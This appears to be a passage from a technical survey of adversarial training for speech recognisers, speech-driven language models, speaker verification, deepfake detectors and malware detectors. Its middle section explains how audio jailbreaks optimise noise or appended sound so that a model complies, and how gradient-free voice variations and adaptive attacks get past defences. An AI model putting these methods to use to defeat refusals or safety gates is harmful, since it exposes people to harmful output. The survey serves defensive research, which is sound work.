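Their training always includes clean recordings. Including clean data left segmentation networks with almost no robustness, but it did less harm in speech recognition, perhaps because the attacked recordings have four times the weight of the clean ones.

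Standard adversarial fine-tuning of Whisper-medium took 2.9 hours per pass through the data on one consumer graphics card, about seven times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. TransferBreaker took 5.2 hours per pass. At this scale a whole run takes less than a day, although Das and Chau had called adversarial training extremely compute-intensive for recognisers.

### Attacks that alter speech features

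The last attack in Liao and colleagues' table alters features that another network has learned to extract from speech, rather than adding noise to the recording. A synthesiser then turns the altered features back into sound. Adversarial training only slightly reduced the attack's effect. WER was 75% on the original Whisper-small and between 67% and 71% on the trained versions, although this was also a transfer attack. In Mandarin, the character error rate fell from 72% to about 66%.

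Re-synthesis alone does not explain these errors, because WER was 6.6% when Liao and colleagues removed the part of the attack that aims to cause errors. Ten volunteers transcribed the attacked recordings with a WER of 5.5%, and when they heard both versions, they could not tell 86% of the attacked recordings from the originals. In a small test with a loudspeaker and smartphones, WER was 78% for attacked recordings and 7% for clean ones.

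This fits the finding from image classification that adversarial training protects poorly against kinds of change not included in training. Re-synthesised speech can differ from the original by much more than 0.02 at many samples and still sound almost the same, so a limit on the change to each sample doesn't describe the attack well. The comparison between attacks is only approximate because Liao and colleagues could not match them by size. They instead chose the strongest setting of each attack that kept three automatic speech-quality scores above a minimum.

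They did not train a recogniser against their own attack. Training against two kinds of attack together worked well for the object detectors in *PBCAT*, but none of these studies tried the equivalent for speech.

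## Speech-driven language models trained to refuse altered requests

Some language models take a spoken question and answer it in text. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker who has the weights can make the model comply by adding faint noise to a recording. Such a recording is a jailbreak, meaning an input that gets around a refusal. In *Defending Speech-enabled LLMs Against Adversarial Jailbreak Threats*, Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025) trained two such models at Amazon to refuse the altered recordings. Under the strongest attack, the larger model answered 71.2% of harmful requests safely, compared with 48.5% after ordinary safety tuning. But the test had only 66 requests and did not measure how often the models refuse harmless questions.

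### From a spoken question to a written answer

A 24-layer audio encoder converts speech into a sequence of features. A small convolutional network shortens this sequence, because a second of speech produces far more features than words. The language model, FLAN-T5, takes the features as input in place of text and generates the answer. Alexos and colleagues used versions of FLAN-T5 with 800 million and 3 billion parameters, both small by current standards. They first trained the system to transcribe 960 hours of audiobooks, then to answer questions from 150 hours of synthetic speech.

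An attacker can compute gradients from the answer back through the language model and the encoder to the audio samples. Audio can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, as *SPIRIT* (2025) points out, whereas someone attacking a text model has to swap whole tokens. *SpeechGuard* (2024), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, showed that barely perceptible noise could undo a speech model's safety training. It proposed adding random noise to the input as a defence.

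### Attacking towards compliance, training towards refusal

Each harmful request x in the training data comes with two answers. One complies ("Sure, I can help you with that") and the other refuses. The attack looks for noise δ that makes the compliant answer more likely. Training then adjusts the weights θ to make the refusal more likely on the same noisy recording:

$$\delta^{*} \approx \arg\min_{\delta}\, L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{comply}}\big), \qquad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{*}),\,y_{\text{refuse}}\big)\Big]$$

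Suppose that on the clean recording, the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the compliant answer 0.05. The attack changes these to 0.1 and 0.8. The loss for complying falls from 3.0 to 0.22, as the attacker wanted, and the loss for refusing rises from 0.11 to 2.3. Training then updates the weights to reduce the loss for refusing.

In the method of Mądry and colleagues, the attack raises the same loss that training lowers. Here the two losses differ, for a practical reason: noise that only made a refusal less likely might produce gibberish, which is no use to the attacker. The drawback is that the model trains only against noise that favours one kind of opening phrase. (The paper's printed formula contains only the attacker's loss and, taken literally, would train the model to comply. Its step-by-step algorithm has the version above.)

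The attack is PGD without the projection step, so only the number and size of the steps limit the noise. Alexos and colleagues left projection out because the noise was already barely perceptible, with a signal-to-noise ratio above 50 dB. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their largest step size, 0.001, because on the usual sample scale a single step of that size lowers the ratio to about 40 dB for speech of ordinary loudness. Either the samples have a different scale or the 50 dB figure applies to weaker attacks.

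### Alternating harmful and helpful speech

Alexos and colleagues alternated between two kinds of training epoch, because a model trained only on harmful requests might learn to refuse everything. In one, the model learned to refuse 4 hours of harmful requests, which were adversarially altered afresh each time using its current weights. In the other, it learned to answer ordinary questions from 25, 50 or 150 hours of clean recordings, depending on the experiment. Training lasted 100 epochs.

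Attacking only the harmful speech saves a great deal of computation. The inner attack for the larger model took 50 steps, so an epoch on the 4 hours of harmful speech took about as much computation as ordinary training on 204 hours. Attacking the 150 hours of helpful speech as well would have raised that to more than 7,800 hours.

Two speech synthesisers generated the harmful speech from text in four existing collections, producing each request in 2 to 26 voices.

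For comparison, Alexos and colleagues also tuned each model for 100 epochs on the same harmful requests without the attack. They do not describe alternating this ordinary safety tuning with helpful epochs, so the two training methods may differ in more than the attack.

### Safety under attack

The table gives results for 50-step white-box attacks at the largest step size. The counts are calculated from the published percentages. "Relevant" is the share of answers that were related to the question.

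| Model | Training | Helpful speech alternated | Safe answers (of 66) | Safety rate | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | No safety training | – | 3 | 4.5% | 53% |
| Smaller | Ordinary safety tuning | – | 5 | 7.6% | 69% |
| Smaller | Adversarial | 25 hours | 17 | 25.8% | 75% |
| Smaller | Adversarial | 50 hours | 22 | 33.3% | 79% |
| Smaller | Adversarial | 150 hours | 13 | 19.7% | 81% |
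| Larger | No safety training | – | 8 | 12.1% | 78% |
| Larger | Ordinary safety tuning | – | 32 | 48.5% | 83% |
| Larger | Adversarial | 25 hours | 12 | 18.2% | 77% |
| Larger | Adversarial | 50 hours | 40 | 60.6% | 84% |
| Larger | Adversarial | 150 hours | 47 | 71.2% | 86% |

Alexos and colleagues put the relative improvement at 45% to 300%. The 300% was for the smaller model, which at its best still gave unsafe answers to two thirds of the requests.

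On clean recordings of harmful requests, adversarial training did slightly better than ordinary safety tuning, with safety rates of 100% versus 97.0% for the larger model and 90.7% versus 85.3% for the smaller one. Its advantage under attack grew with the attack's step size. At a step size of 0.0001, the larger model's safety rate was 93.9% with adversarial training and 78.8% with ordinary tuning. Both rates were still falling at 0.001, the largest step size tested. For most models, the safety rate had nearly levelled off by the hundredth step.

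Relevance also improved, but this is weak evidence of usefulness because the scores come from answers to the same attacked harmful requests. There is no figure for how often the models refuse harmless questions, and that rate can be very high after safety tuning. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, tried several forms of ordinary safety tuning on Qwen-Audio. One cut the share of harmful answers from 56.65% to 0.34%, but the model then refused 85.49% of harmless questions.

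The amount of helpful speech affected the two models' safety differently. With only 25 hours, the larger model was much less safe than after ordinary safety tuning, and Alexos and colleagues give no reason beyond saying that larger models benefit from more. The smaller model did best with 50 hours, and they suggest that 150 made it overfit. Another possibility is that the helpful epochs may have weakened its refusals. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three audio models on only harmless speech. In the worst case, when they picked the harmless questions closest in meaning to harmful ones, the share of harmful requests that a model answered rose from 4.62% to 87.12%. Random selections usually did less damage. Neither overfitting nor weakened refusals would explain why the larger model became safer with every increase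 in helpful speech.

### How much 66 requests can show

The larger model answered 47 of the 66 requests safely, compared with 32 after ordinary safety tuning. Treating the two results as independent samples, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 39 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gain, but its size is very uncertain. The evidence comparing different amounts of helpful speech is weaker still. The larger model's drop to 12 safe answers with 25 hours is too big to dismiss, but the smaller model's counts of 22, 17 and 13 could easily come out in a different order on another 66 requests.

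The test requests were also synthetic, made the same way as the training data. Real voices and recordings made in a room might give different results.

A language model judged whether each answer was safe. When four people labelled 100 answers, the judge had found only 65% of those they considered unsafe. If it missed 35% of unsafe answers throughout and never flagged a safe one, the adversarially trained larger model would have given about 29 unsafe answers instead of the 19 counted, and the safety-tuned one about 52 instead of 34. Their safety rates would be 56% and 21%, so both models would be less safe than reported, but the gap between them would be wider. This correction can't be exactly right, because it would give the smaller model 68 unsafe answers out of 66 even at its best.

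Alexos and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the same judge scored every model, but this holds only if the judge misses unsafe answers at the same rate for each model. If adversarial training makes unsafe answers harder to recognise, for instance because they open with an apology, some of the measured gain comes from the judge's errors.

The study gives reasonable evidence that training on a few hours of attacked speech can make the larger model harder to jailbreak with this attack. It gives much less evidence about other attacks. The test used the same kind of attack and the same step size as training. It did not include transfer attacks or gradient-free attacks, which might have exposed gradient masking.

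### Later defences

Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, survey this field and list two other defences that retrain the model, neither of which uses adversarial training. The only defences they tested themselves were a filter and a cautionary prompt. They also found that an attacker doesn't need gradients. Trying 20 versions of each request, with different accents, emotions, speeds and so on, produced a harmful answer for 45.8% of requests, on average over ten undefended models. Nobody has tested the Amazon models against this attack.

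The closest successor to the Amazon study is a method for audio models that write out their reasoning before answering. Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rebellion*, put the inner attack inside the network instead of in the recording. It shifts the model's internal representations by an amount ε, of at most size ρ, in the direction that most raises the loss on safe answers:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\; \tfrac12\, L_{\epsilon}(w;\,\text{harmful}) + \tfrac12\, L(w;\,\text{harmless})$$

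The method approximates the maximum with a single gradient step, which takes much less computation than 50 steps on the audio. The training data were 1,000 harmful requests with reasoned refusals and 2,000 harmless questions.

The test used AdvWave, a white-box attack that adds a stretch of sound to the end of the request. The sound is optimised to make the model skip its reasoning and begin its answer with "Sure". Huang and colleagues recomputed the attack for each version of Qwen2-Audio, a model with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

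| Length of added sound | Ordinary reasoning training | Rebellion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 26.25% | 1.25% |
| 6 seconds | 85% | 8.75% |
| 9 seconds | 90% | 28.75% |
| 12 seconds | 90% | 32.5% |

Accuracy on school mathematics stayed at 36.3%, and accuracy on biology questions rose from 43.55% to 46.13%. The percentages in the table are all multiples of 1.25, which suggests a test of about 80 requests. The 1.25% may therefore represent a single answer.

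With 12 seconds of added sound, 65% of the Rebellion model's answers began with "Sure", twice the share that were harmful. In many cases the model started to comply, then reasoned about safety and refused. Huang and colleagues see this as a strength of their training. However, the attack optimised only the opening words, so it often met its objective without producing a harmful answer. An attack that optimised more of the answer might do better.

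The two other retraining methods in the survey dealt with easier threats. *SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) addressed the shortage of harmful audio for training. It used gradients to construct encoder outputs that the model would describe as containing a given harmful activity, then trained the model to refuse requests about them. Each output took about 12 seconds to construct on one consumer graphics card. The training cut Qwen2-Audio's average share of harmful answers from 20.18% to 2.26%, compared with 11.93% for safety tuning on text alone, but the model's score for spoken conversation fell from 5.47 to 4.87. Training on pairs of better and worse answers instead gave 4.90% harmful answers and a conversation score of 5.57. The method used gradients to find content the model would recognise, not inputs that would make it fail, and the tests included no noise computed against the model.

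Yang and colleagues trained the model to move its internal representations of harmful questions towards those that lead to refusal, and its representations of harmless questions away from them. On Qwen2-Audio, the rate of harmful answers to spoken questions with a text instruction fell from 28.11% to 5.94%, while refusals of harmless questions rose from 1.31% to 2.06%. They tested the model on plain harmful questions and warned that jailbreaks might still work.

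A later comparison supports this. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) retrained the method on their own data and tested it on three collections of audio jailbreaks. The rate of unsafe answers fell slightly on two of them, from 12.55% to 11.61% and from 42.45% to 38.71%, but rose from 16.70% to 26.32% on the third. The rate of refusals of harmless questions rose by 11 percentage points.

Their own defence builds on the finding that the middle layers of a jailbroken model often still encode that a request is harmful, even though the model doesn't refuse it. A small trained network, the gate, estimates the risk from those layers. If the risk is high, it switches on extra weights in the later layers that steer the model towards refusing. Across six models, this lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4%, or to 2.6% on collections left out of training. The refusal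 rate for harmless questions rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points.

Liao, Chiu and colleagues trained the gate on existing jailbreaks, without an inner attack, and did not test adaptive attacks. An attacker with the weights could search for noise that both lowers the gate's estimate and makes the model comply. The discriminator in the AARD object detector had a similar role, and PGD with small steps evaded it.

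## Speaker verification and fake-speech detection: training against worst-case filters

A system that grants access by voice needs two checks. Speaker verification tests whether a recording comes from the person the speaker claims to be. Anti-spoofing tests whether the recording is real speech or the output of a speech synthesiser or voice converter. A good clone of a user's voice may pass the first check, so the second has to catch it. Researchers have adversarially trained models for both checks, mostly against added noise.

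Alavi (2026), in *Training Speech Deepfake Detectors Against Worst-Case Filters*, trained anti-spoofing detectors against filters that change the tone of a recording. Under a filter attack on real-world recordings, these detectors made fewer errors than detectors trained with random filters. However, a later experiment in the study suggests that stopping ordinary training at a better moment may help about as much.

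### Speaker recognisers and added noise

Current systems use a network to turn a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*). The system stores an embedding for each enrolled user and accepts a caller whose embedding is similar enough to the stored one. In a related task, identification, the system picks the most likely speaker from a fixed list.

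The main results on adversarial training come from speaker identification, where an attack usually counts as successful if the model names any wrong speaker. An impostor has the harder task of matching one particular person, so the figures below don't show how often an impostor would be accepted.

Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, found that the strongest attacks reduced a recogniser's accuracy from 94% to 0%, and that PGD training was the best of the defences they tried. The same group, which includes Shrikanth Narayanan of the University of Southern California, then looked for a stronger inner attack. Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training*, used PGD to raise the sum of three losses:

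$$L_{\text{adv}} = L_{\text{CE}} + L_{\text{FS}} + L_{\text{margin}}, \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\max(s_{\text{true}} - s_{\text{other}} + 50,\; 0)$$

The first is the usual cross-entropy. The second is feature scattering, which, as in speech recognition, measures how far the outputs have moved from those for the clean recordings. The third, the margin loss, compares the true speaker's score with the highest score of any other speaker. If these scores are 12 and 9, the loss is −53. If the attack changes them to 8 and 11, the loss rises to −47, and the attack can keep raising it until the wrong speaker leads by 50.

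Pal and colleagues trained on recordings of 251 LibriSpeech speakers, giving clean and attacked recordings equal weight. Attacks could change each audio sample by at most 0.002, which gave a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 dB. The table gives accuracy under white-box attacks; "margin attack" means PGD on the margin loss.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps | Margin attack, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
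| Ordinary | 99.55% | 6.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM | 97.64% | 57.04% | 9.59% | 12.37% |
| Feature scattering, 10 steps | 96.12% | 82.85% | 53.19% | 32.54% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 97.30% | 88.78% | 75.55% | 75.34% |
| Hybrid, 10 steps | 97.68% | 90.06% | 78.84% | 78.52% |

The hybrid attack adds about three points to what PGD training achieves, without lowering clean accuracy. Several checks are evidence against gradient masking. Accuracy stayed fairly stable from 10 to 100 attack steps, remained above 97% under transfer attacks, and fell towards zero under large attack budgets. Mixing in clean data did not ruin robustness here, as it had in segmentation.

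Training against larger attack budgets lowers clean accuracy much more. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, tested a recogniser that identified 40 speakers with 100% accuracy on clean recordings. A multi-step attack with a budget of 0.001 reduced this to 2.3%. PGD training at that budget gave 97.2% on clean recordings and 90.3% under attack, but only 19.8% when the attack's budget was raised to 0.01. Training at 0.01 raised accuracy under the stronger attack to 39.2% but cut clean accuracy to 70.9%. Above 0.01, PGD training did not converge.

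Joshi and colleagues' own defences relied mainly on processing the recording before it reached the recogniser, rather than on changing the recogniser's training. One passed the recording through a vocoder, a network that rebuilds speech from a spectrogram. At a budget of 0.01, accuracy was 99.5% when the attacker could only approximate the vocoder's gradients, but 0.8% when the attacker could compute them exactly. Another defence added loud random noise to every recording, after fine-tuning the recogniser to cope with it, and kept 97.7% accuracy at the same budget. That is far better than adversarial training, but the attacks they list do not average their gradients over the random noise, and an attack that did might lower the accuracy.

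### One filter for every fake

Work on anti-spoofing also began with added noise. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022) trained detectors against several attacks and reported acceptable results under white-box and transfer attacks. Results were less encouraging in a later benchmark, *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), where adversarially trained detectors still had an average equal error rate (EER) under attack of 28% if they worked on raw audio and 18% if they worked on spectrograms.

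Noise that fools a detector on one recording often fails on another, or after a slight distortion. *Malafide* (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by attacking with a filter, which replaces each audio sample with a weighted sum of that sample and its neighbours. If the weights, called taps, are 0.2 for the previous sample, 1 for the sample itself and −0.1 for the next one, a sample of 50 between neighbours of 40 and 60 becomes 8 + 50 − 6 = 52. Because the taps stay the same throughout the recording, the filter strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, like the tone controls on an amplifier.

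Malafide learns one filter for each speech generator. It freezes the detector, passes many fakes through the filter and adjusts the filter's taps by gradient steps so that the detector scores the fakes as real. After each step it resets the centre tap to 1, which keeps the original speech dominant. The attacker can then apply the filter in real time to any new fake from that generator. One filter weakened the sound around 450 Hz, 900 Hz and several higher frequencies, which indicates that the detector had been finding traces of synthesis there.

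Panariello and colleagues learned the filters on half of the test fakes and applied them to the other half. The table gives the highest EER across seven filter lengths.

| Detector | No filter | Filter learned on the same detector | Filter learned on another detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.7% | 13.9% | 2.4% |
| RawNet2 | 3.3% | 22.0% | 23.9% |
| Self-supervised (wav2vec 2.0) | 1.0% | 12.3% | 3.6% |

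RawNet2 did slightly worse against a filter optimized for another model than against one optimized for RawNet2 itself, so the white-box search had not found the worst filter. Longer filters added audible reverberation, but with a 257-tap filter the fakes still resembled their target speakers closely enough to defeat a system that combined speaker verification with AASIST, raising its joint equal error rate from 1.2% to 11.2%.

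### Eight filters trained alongside the detector

Alavi's detector, XLSR-AASIST, puts AASIST's final layers on top of a large network pre-trained on unlabelled speech. With standard training, it had an EER of 0.5% on ASVspoof 2019, the usual benchmark, and 11.0% on In-the-Wild, a collection of real-world recordings. Malafide filters raised the EERs to 14.0% and 37.2%.

The standard recipe already includes randomly drawn filters and noise. But the attacker doesn't draw a filter at random, so Alavi trained against the worst filter in a limited family:

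$$\mathcal{H}_\varepsilon = \{\,h = \delta + v \;:\; v_c = 0,\;\; \lVert v\rVert_2^2 \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

Here δ is a filter with a centre tap of 1 and zeros elsewhere, which leaves the sound unchanged. The other taps, v, change the sound, and the sum of their squares may not exceed the energy budget ε. Alavi used 257 taps. With ε = 0.25, each of the 256 taps in v could be about 0.03 if all were the same size.

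This budget allows much larger changes to the samples than noise training does. For a sound with equal energy at all frequencies, a filter at the 0.25 limit adds a component with a quarter of the sound's energy, while noise at 30 dB adds a thousandth of the sound's energy.

During training, each recording goes through the detector twice, once unfiltered and once through one of eight stored filters:

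$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(f_\theta(x),y) + L(f_\theta(h_k * x),y)\,\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,1-\cos\big(e(x),\,e(h_k * x)\big)\big]$$

The asterisk means applying filter k to recording x. The last term, the consistency loss, penalises any difference in direction between the detector's internal features e for the two versions.

Four of the filters learn to make fake speech look real, and the other four learn to make real speech look fake. If training applied the first four only to fakes, the detector could learn to recognise those filters and label their output as fake, without learning anything about synthetic speech. Alavi therefore chooses a filter at random for each recording, whatever its class, but updates each filter only on recordings of the class it learns to disguise.

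The backward pass that updates the detector also supplies the gradients for the taps, as in free adversarial training. The method moves each filter one step in a direction that raises the loss, then resets the centre tap to 1. If the energy of the other taps exceeds the budget, it scales them down. For example, with a budget of 0.25 and an energy of 0.36, it multiplies them by 5/6.

Each batch has 14 recordings for eight filters, fewer than two per filter on average, so the gradient from a single batch is unreliable. The filters are therefore updated using a moving average of past gradients. Without this averaging, their energy never rose above 0.19, however large the budget. Each filter also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of restarting at each step, which keeps the filters from becoming too similar.

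For comparison, Alavi trained detectors with a new random filter for each recording, scaled to the same energy budget. An epoch took 4.4 minutes with the standard recipe, 6.7 with random filters and 6.9 with worst-case filters. Nearly all the extra time comes from processing each recording twice, and searching for worst-case filters adds only about 3%.

### Two preregistered studies

Alavi preregistered both comparisons of worst-case and random filters by fixing the hypotheses, data and tests in time-stamped files before any test results existed. The attacker had access to each detector's weights and trained a new Malafide filter against it for 1,500 steps, with no energy limit.

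In the first study, training against worst-case filters did no better than training against random ones. The energy budgets, chosen on validation data, were 4 for worst-case filters and 1 for random filters. The main measure was the average EER over four tests: the filter attack on ASVspoof 2019, telephone recordings, unfamiliar audio compression and unattacked In-the-Wild recordings. This average was 6.77% with worst-case filters and 5.86% with random ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Under the filter attack alone, the EERs were almost equal, at 6.92% and 6.73% respectively.

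Worst-case filters had also done better with budgets of 0.25 and 1 than with 4. This could have been chance, so Alavi preregistered a second study to test it, in which both methods used the two smaller budgets. Alavi trained five new versions of each detector, ten in all, from different random seeds. The main test was a filter attack on In-the-Wild that no detector had faced before.

This time the hypothesis held. The EER under attack was 28.7% after training with worst-case filters and 36.7% after training with random filters, a difference of 8.0 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 10.6). Worst-case training did better for nine of the ten seeds. On the five new seeds alone, it did better every time, by 7.1 points on average. But on unattacked recordings, the five new worst-case detectors did worse than the random-filter ones, by 2.1 points on In-the-Wild and 0.8 points with unfamiliar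 compression.

The ten seeds matter because results varied widely between training runs. Under the ASVspoof attack, the standard detector's EER had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across five seeds, so a gap of a few points between two single runs could easily be due to chance. Preregistration keeps the failed hypothesis on record and separates predictions from patterns found afterwards, which can look stronger than they are. With the smaller budgets, which Alavi chose after seeing the ASVspoof results, worst-case training had an EER under attack of 5.1% on the original five seeds but 7.4% on the new ones.

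An EER of 28.7% is still poor. On two of the seeds, lengthening the attack from 1,500 to 4,500 steps raised the EER from 32.3% to 36.1% after training with worst-case filters and from 38.8% to 41.8% after training with random ones. If the threshold were fixed beforehand at the EER point for unattacked speech, the share of fakes accepted would be at least as high as these EERs.

Malafide filters only the fakes, so a detector could do well by rejecting filtered audio. Alavi checked this by filtering the real speech too. The EER was then 24.7% with worst-case filters and 25.5% with random ones. A detector that rejected all filtered audio would have done much worse. Filters learned on the standard detector were weaker than those learned on the trained detectors. The opposite result would have been a sign of gradient masking.

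### Filters compared with added noise

Alavi also compared worst-case filters with the standard recipe and with adversarial training on added noise. Most of this comparison was exploratory, not preregistered. The table gives the average EER over five seeds, so the figure for worst-case filters on In-the-Wild differs slightly from the ten-seed result.

| Training | ASVspoof 2019, attacked | In-the-Wild, attacked | ASVspoof 2019, clean | In-the-Wild, clean |
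|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.0% | 37.2% | 0.5% | 11.0% |
| Random filters | 8.7% | 36.7% | 1.6% | 13.2% |
| Worst-case filters | 5.1% | 27.8% | 1.5% | 13.1% |
| Added noise, one step | 6.4% | 44.9% | 1.4% | 11.5% |

Training against worst-case filters roughly tripled the error rate on clean ASVspoof recordings and raised it by about two points on In-the-Wild. Under attack on In-the-Wild, the detector trained this way beat the standard detector by 9.4 points in the table, with an advantage in four of the five seeds. A difference that large could plausibly arise by chance (p = 0.13).

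Training on added noise worked nearly as well as training against worst-case filters on ASVspoof, but on In-the-Wild it made the detector worse than the standard one. Testing only on ASVspoof would not have revealed this. However, Alavi tried only one untuned version, with one-step noise at 30 dB. This is simpler than Kawa and colleagues' training, so the result is weak evidence of how well a stronger version would do.

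### When to stop training

Training produces a slightly different detector after every epoch, and developers keep one of these checkpoints. Alavi usually kept the checkpoint with the lowest error on validation fakes, some of which were compressed. Those fakes came from the same six speech generators as the training data, so this rule could favour a detector that had learned those generators' quirks.

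After the two main studies, Alavi tried choosing the checkpoint by combining the usual validation error with the error on fakes from four unfamiliar generators, measured both without an attack and under a short filter attack. The final scores came from another four generators and different speakers. The table gives the EER under attack, then on clean recordings, averaged over three seeds.

| Training | Usual checkpoint | Checkpoint chosen on unfamiliar generators |
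|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.4% / 10.5% | 18.3% / 5.1% |
| Random filters, budget 1 | 33.7% / 13.3% | 25.2% / 9.3% |
| Worst-case filters, budget 1 | 31.7% / 13.0% | 19.5% / 10.5% |
| Added noise, one step | 33.7% / 14.8% | 22.5% / 7.4% |

With the better checkpoint, the standard detector was about as robust as the one trained on worst-case filters and made half as many errors on clean speech. Across the experiment's 48 runs, the new rule typically selected a checkpoint from the first or second epoch rather than the seventh. This is probably because longer training makes the detector depend on details of the six training generators, and a filter can easily remove those details.

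This greatly weakens the case for using worst-case training to improve on a standard detector. It has less effect on the preregistered comparison between worst-case and random filters. Under the new rule, worst-case filters still beat random ones by 5.7 points, and did so for all three seeds.

The checkpoint result is exploratory. It used only three seeds, and the fakes used to choose checkpoints came from the same collection, ASVspoof 5, as those used to score them. The standard detector's improved figures also came from a longer training run than the others. Alavi has not yet tried the new rule on the test sets of the main studies.

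Part of the benefit of worst-case filters seems to come from reusing the same filters for many steps. In another control, eight fixed random filters did as well as the worst-case ones at the usual checkpoint but 7.6 points worse at the better checkpoint, so updating the filters seems to matter there.

### Other approaches

*Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes a system built at Resemble AI that tries sequences of everyday audio changes (compression, noise, echo and simulated internet calls) until the company's own detector gives the wrong answer. The developers then retrain the detector on what the search finds, similar to the repeated rounds of attack and retraining used against printed patches. *DeePen* (2025) reports that retraining on just one of 17 such changes can also protect against seemingly unrelated ones.

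In *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026) instead estimated an upper limit on how often randomly chosen changes fool a detector. When a filter removed all sound above a random frequency between 2,500 and 3,000 Hz, the estimated chance of an error was below one in 100,000 for 97.7% of 300 test recordings. With a much wider range of filters, which kept only one band of frequencies, the share of recordings below that threshold fell to 0.3%. These limits are useful for ordinary distortion but much less so for attacks, because an attacker can search for a rare filter that works.

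*ELEAT-SAGA* (Asali, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot, 2026) combines speaker verification and anti-spoofing in one system. The system multiplies the speaker embedding by an anti-spoofing score between 0 and 1, which shrinks the embedding almost to nothing when a recording seems fake. The "alternating training" in the method's name means switching at random between the two tasks, updating the layers for one while freezing those for the other, and is not adversarial training. When the system trains on speaker data, which contain only real speech, it sets the anti-spoofing score to 1 so that a wrong score can't interfere.

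The system had a joint EER of 1.22% on ASVspoof 2019, compared with 1.71% for adding the scores of two separate models. The 1.22% is for ordinary fakes, not ones altered to fool the system. Its anti-spoofing score relies on AASIST, which Malafide filters fool easily. A filter that raised this score would let the speaker embedding through.

Diffusion-based purification leaves the detector unchanged and tries to remove the attack from the recording. A diffusion model learns to turn noise back into realistic data, so adding noise to a recording and then removing it can erase a small adversarial change, but it can also erase the traces that reveal a fake. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) therefore clean each recording lightly first and check how much the detector's score changes. They clean it thoroughly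 only if the score for real speech drops sharply, which suggests an attack.

The table gives the EER without and with this defence. The attack is PGD with a budget of 0.005 per sample.

| Detector | Clean | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.2% / 1.8% | 61.9% / 4.3% | 64.2% / 25.0% |
| RawGAT-ST | 1.3% / 1.7% | 21.0% / 4.3% | 23.3% / 13.3% |

The defence harms clean performance less than Alavi's training does, but it loses much of its protection once the attacker knows about it. The adaptive attack kept the change in score just below the threshold, which cut the share of attacked recordings flagged from more than 90% to about a third. On AASIST, rounding the audio samples to coarser values did better against an adaptive attack, with an EER of 16.7%. Kayhan and Yan limited the adaptive attack to 20 steps because each step was slow, and they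 warn that a longer attack might do more damage.

The defence is also slow. With AASIST on one graphics card, it took about 8 seconds to process an unattacked recording and 45 seconds to process an attacked one. Worst-case filter training does not slow a detector in use. The two defences also address different threats, since Kayhan and Yan tested added noise and Alavi's main tests used filters.

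## Which changes a malicious program can undergo and still work

To attack a malware detector, or train one on realistic attacks, researchers have to know which changes leave a program working. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues set out four constraints on such changes in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) and designed an attack on Android malware detectors to meet them. Every altered app they managed to build got past the detectors. A 2026 re-test found that many of these apps probably did not behave as they should, but that smaller changes could fool the same detectors and leave most apps working.

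### From a program to a list of features

Many malware detectors classify a file using a list of numbers computed from it, called features. Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, distinguish static features, computed without running the file, from dynamic features, computed by watching it run in an isolated test environment. Researchers call the set of possible files the problem space and the set of possible feature lists the feature space.

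Drebin, the main detector in Pierazzi and colleagues' study, uses static yes-or-no features, such as whether an Android app requests a certain permission or contains a certain web address. Each feature has a weight and, in simplified form, Drebin flags an app if the weights of its features add up to more than zero.

For example, a malicious app might secretly send text messages to expensive numbers. A toy detector scores apps by adding the weights of whichever of these five features they have: sending texts (+4), a help page (−1), a map (−4), location access (+2) and a calendar (−2). The malicious app has the first two features, so it scores 3. In this example, a map can't work without location access.

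| Change to the features | Score | Flagged? | Does a working malicious app match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Remove sending texts | −1 | No | No, because the app can no longer do its harm |
| Add a map | −1 | No | No, because the map needs location access |
| Add a map and location access | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Add a map, location access and a calendar | −1 | No | Yes |

Five yes-or-no features allow 32 combinations, but only 12 of them match a working version of this app. An attack that considers only the feature values could evade detection by changing one feature, but neither of the two changes that would do so produces a usable app.

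Finding a program that matches a given set of features is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. Many programs share the same features (two apps that text different numbers, for example), and some combinations of features match no working program. An image classifier's gradient shows how to adjust each colour value, but a malware classifier's gradient can show only which features an attacker would like to change. It can't show how to edit the program, because a yes-or-no feature simply switches when the right piece of code appears, which leaves no gradient to follow from the features back to the file.

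### Side effects

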